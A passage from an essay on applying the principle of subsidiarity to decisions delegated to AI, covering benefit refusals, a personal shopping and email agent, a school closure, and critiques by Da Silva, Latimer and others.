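So the software may grant claims, but a caseworker should decide refusals. The software will sometimes pay people who aren't entitled, which costs the treasury money, but the treasury's auditors can check a sample of grants. A claimant who is wrongly refused and can't pay the rent is in a much worse position to find and prove the mistake. This division of work also depends on the caseworker catching errors, which the office can test by planting some.

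### An agent that shops and writes emails

Suppose a woman has a personal agent, such as OpenAI's Dots, that can buy things and send emails from her accounts. She may decide how it spends her money and what it writes in her name, with some exceptions. For example, she can't authorise it to spend her sister's half of a joint account, or to promise a customer something that only her employer may promise.

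She also sets the objective, such as "Keep the kitchen stocked for under $400 a month", which leaves the choice of shop open. The agent's maker could remove that choice by instructing the agent, through a default setting she never sees, to use whichever shop the maker prefers.

The questions of help and gain matter much less when a woman bored by grocery shopping hands it to an agent, because they protect people from having a decision taken away, and she gives this one up by choice. She could shop well enough alone, but the test doesn't require her to show that the agent does it better, and she may even accept slightly worse groceries for a free evening. The questions would matter again if her bank or landlord dealt only with customers who had an agent.

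Whether she can reverse a decision matters most. She can return the wrong coffee, but if the agent emails her landlord to give notice on her flat, she may lose the flat. The agent can therefore buy ordinary goods within limits, while she approves any message that makes a commitment or discloses something private. Price is a poor guide to which actions need her approval, since the email costs nothing. OpenAI's rule that users approve each payment made through its wallet is stricter than necessary for a box of tea, but a sensible place to start.

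Her limits also have to cover total spending. If she allows any purchase under $50 and the agent places 30 orders of $40, it spends $1,200 without breaking the rule.

The people who receive an AI agent's messages didn't agree to its user delegating them. If a friend receives a cold refusal to a wedding invitation, he should be able to find out whether the user wrote it herself, and she has to answer for it if the agent did. A short weekly list of what the agent has bought, promised and declined would help her answer for its actions.

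### Which school to close

A town can no longer afford all its primary schools and must close Hill School or River School. Closing either would save the same amount. The education ministry offers software that forecasts pupil numbers, costs and journey times better than anyone at the town hall could.

| School closed | Pupils who must travel further | Extra minutes for each | Total extra minutes |
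|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 60 | 25 | 1,500 |
| River | 150 | 10 | 1,500 |

Even perfect forecasts wouldn't determine whether to close River or Hill, because the totals are equal. Someone who cares most about sparing young children a long journey would close River, while someone who wants to disrupt as few families as possible would close Hill. The town also has to consider things the table omits, such as which neighbourhood lost its library last year.

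The question of the objective therefore decides this case. Until the town settles what it cares about, there is no neutral standard by which the software could choose better than the council, so the test can't show whether delegating the decision would bring a gain.

The council could set the weights and let the software apply them. With two schools this changes very little, because councillors who set the weights know which school they are closing. If a city had to close ten schools out of eighty, the software could find combinations that no councillor would have thought of. That would be valuable, provided the council saw several combinations and understood how they differed.

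The council is less obviously the right body to hold this decision. The parents at each school are closer to the decision, but each group would presumably vote to close the other school. The council covers both schools, so it can weigh one group's interests against the other's. But if a third of River's pupils come from the next town, their parents can't vote in the council's elections, and a body covering both towns might be better.

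The council can decide whether to close the school if it has forecasts from the ministry and some money to consult residents. It should be careful, because a closure is hard to reverse once teachers leave and the building is put to other uses. Keeping the building empty for two years would allow the school to reopen. Councillors can also explain their choice at a public meeting and be voted out over it. The council should therefore make the decision and use the software for the forecasts.

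### Where the approaches disagree

The table below compares the Catholic and EU versions of subsidiarity with meaningful human control and the efficiency rule.

| Decision | Catholic teaching | EU test | Meaningful human control | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acne prescription | Software helps; it replaces the doctor only where care is out of reach | Software, if doctors can't reach enough patients and it can | Software, if a physician understands it and answers for it | Software, once its errors and running costs total less |
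| Benefit refusal | Caseworker, with help | A national system, if local offices fall short and it does better | Software, if it responds to the right reasons and someone answers for it | Whoever has the lower total, once someone has weighted the errors |
| Shopping and emails | The user, who may hand over errands | Silent, since no public bodies compete | The agent, within an agenda that the user sets and revises | The agent, wherever it chooses better |
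| School closure | The council, with residents taking part | The council, unless the objective is regional | Anyone whose system follows the town's reasons, even a distant company | Whoever predicts best, once someone has set the weights |

Efficiency and Catholic teaching come closest to agreeing on acne, where the stakes are low and doctors can easily correct a poor choice. Even there, a defender of efficiency would stop requiring doctors' approval as soon as it cost more than it saved, while Catholic teaching would first require proof that patients can't get care with the requirement in place.

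The decision about the school produces the widest disagreement. As with the town's traffic lights, a well-run company could meet the conditions for human control and still choose which neighbourhood loses its school. The ministry could change the result of the EU test by making "balanced school provision across the region" the objective.

### Da Silva's objection

Someone could have reached most of these verdicts without mentioning subsidiarity. The deciding consideration was patients' access to safe treatment in the acne case, fairness to people who don't appeal in the benefit case, irreversible harm in the email case, and democracy in the school case. Da Silva (2022) makes the same objection to the principle in general in *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers*, arguing that subsidiarity alone doesn't allocate powers because the interests behind it determine the allocation.

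Da Silva distinguishes who may hold authority from who should hold which power. A province and a city may both be fit to govern because each has its own culture and elected institutions. That makes both candidates to control language policy, but it doesn't settle which one should. Some writers argue that cities deserve more power because every reason for empowering provinces also applies to cities, but on Da Silva's view they have shown only that cities are candidates too. Similarly, Utah's medical board and its AI office are both candidates to supervise medical software, since either could reasonably do it.

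Da Silva sets several standards for a principle that allocates powers. The four cases give mixed results.

**It should give concrete guidance.** The test gave a definite result in each case, but it mostly relied on existing law to identify who holds the decision. It doesn't explain, for example, why an adult needs anyone's permission to buy an acne cream, because it starts from the fact that prescribers hold that decision now.

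**The test's results should be acceptable.** Probably few people would object to the verdicts on the school or the emails. This is weak support for the test, because the six questions were built with such cases in mind.

**The subsidiarity test should explain some of the allocations that countries have made.** Utah's staged review resembles the test, but the state describes its approach in terms of harm, without mentioning the closest or smallest body. It is less willing to try out an AI system when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

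**It should favour the closest level.** In the school case, the test did not select the parents at each school, although they were the closest people. Da Silva doubts that closeness can be made precise. In one example, a province runs a park inside a city, mostly for people from the suburbs. If an epidemic raises the question of closing the park, it is unclear whether the city or the suburbs are more affected.

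**It should add something to the values behind it.** The help question meets this standard best. A careful defender of efficiency would also consider giving caseworkers better software, but would still replace them if that gave better results. Under the help question, we stop looking for improvements once the caseworkers are good enough. The doubt about whether Utah's pilot needs to go beyond its first stage also came from this question.

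Da Silva could answer that this rule, too, rests on an underlying interest, people's interest in acting for themselves. The legal philosopher John Finnis would agree, since in *Subsidiarity's Roots and History* (2016) he calls self-direction the principle's deepest rationale and holds that it deserves respect even at some loss of efficiency. They would still disagree about whether people should appeal to subsidiarity or directly to that interest. Da Silva prefers the direct appeal because it lets people weigh the interest openly against others. That is good advice when someone has time to weigh them, but a busy official deciding on fifty software contracts may do better with six questions.

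The objection is weaker against single decisions than against whole fields of policy. Da Silva separates issues, such as approving a particular licence, from subjects, such as healthcare, and thinks subsidiarity can at best handle issues one at a time. The four cases are issues or narrow groups of issues. The test would be much less useful for deciding who should govern medical AI in general, because the answers about help and gain would differ from drug to drug and change as the software improved.

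The word "can" is another weakness in the test, because a holder may be able to make a decision but not make it. In 2021 Canada's Supreme Court upheld a federal law on carbon emissions. Everyone in the case agreed that the provinces were able to set their own standards, but several had chosen not to. Da Silva takes the ruling as evidence that any Canadian presumption for local control is very weak. A town council might likewise be able to choose a school but postpone the choice every year until the money for all the schools runs out. The test should treat a holder who won't act as unable to act once the delay seriously harms others. But the reason for this amendment is to prevent harm, so it gives Da Silva another example of an underlying interest determining who should decide.

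Rival principles may work no better than subsidiarity. In *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept*, Da Silva and Weinstock describe an argument by Colin Rowe that the main alternatives, including the principle that everyone affected should have a say, are either too general to guide decisions or too narrow to apply widely. Rowe proposes that a group of citizens may claim power over a subject only if it requires that power to meet specified needs and has an active, shared idea of the subject. A town that has argued about its schools for years would have a good claim to power over them. Rowe's conditions would not help much in Utah, because the board and the AI office act for the same citizens.

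### Latimer and the burden of proof

Trevor Latimer's "Against Subsidiarity" (2018) argues against the presumption in favour of lower levels, in the version associated with the EU. As Da Silva reports, Latimer thinks the main arguments for it face empirical problems. One is that local power protects people from a central tyrant, but other arrangements may protect them better. If local offices know their claimants well in one region and badly in another, a general presumption will be wrong in one of them. It seems better to look at each case without favouring any level.

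Someone often has to decide before there is enough evidence to settle the question. Suppose Nolla's first 100 patients have no serious adverse events. There would be a 37% chance of this even if the true rate were 1 in 100, so neither the company nor its critics can show whether the rate is below or above 1%. The side that has to prove its case will lose, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. After 500 patients without a serious event, a rate of 1 in 100 would be very unlikely, and the burden of proof would matter much less.

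Andreas Follesdal holds a related view. According to Da Silva and Weinstock, he accepts much of the criticism of subsidiarity as a way to allocate powers, but still thinks it can guide, if imperfectly, how bodies use their authority and how others review that use.

Latimer's supporters can ask why the burden of proof should favour whoever holds the decision now. One good reason is that handing a decision over too soon is harder to correct than keeping it too long. A council that has kept a decision can hand it over next year, but one that has handed it over may find in ten years that nobody on its staff can make it. This reason is strong for complex work such as planning schools, but weak for buying groceries. It must also be weighed against the harm to patients who go untreated while the company collects its evidence. That harm could justify a low standard of proof for a mild cream, but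 the state should demand much more for heart drugs.

The test can also put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Da Silva and Weinstock warn that if lower bodies must first show that they are capable, and few can, subsidiarity will usually move power upwards. The help question should therefore be worded so that a ministry that wants to take over benefit claims has to show that local offices fall short even with good software and enough staff. If the offices had to prove their competence first, those with the least money for studies would be the first to lose their decisions.

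Subsidiarity may have a clearer role outside the division of power among governments. Da Silva (2025) argues in *Subsidiarity, states, and intermediate groups* that the principle can still make a distinct contribution where a state and a group such as a church or a university each claim their own domain. If River School belonged to a church, the town would have to ask whether it had the authority to close the school, as well as which closure did less harm. The town could stop funding the school, but the church would have a serious claim to decide whether to keep it open without the money.

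Somebody also has to judge whether the evidence meets the burden of proof. In Utah, the office that runs the pilot programme does this with the licensing division. The office must by law audit the companies, and outside firms and universities check the software's decisions. But the office also has a mandate to foster innovation, and the medical board, which raised the strongest doubts about the refill pilot, can only advise.
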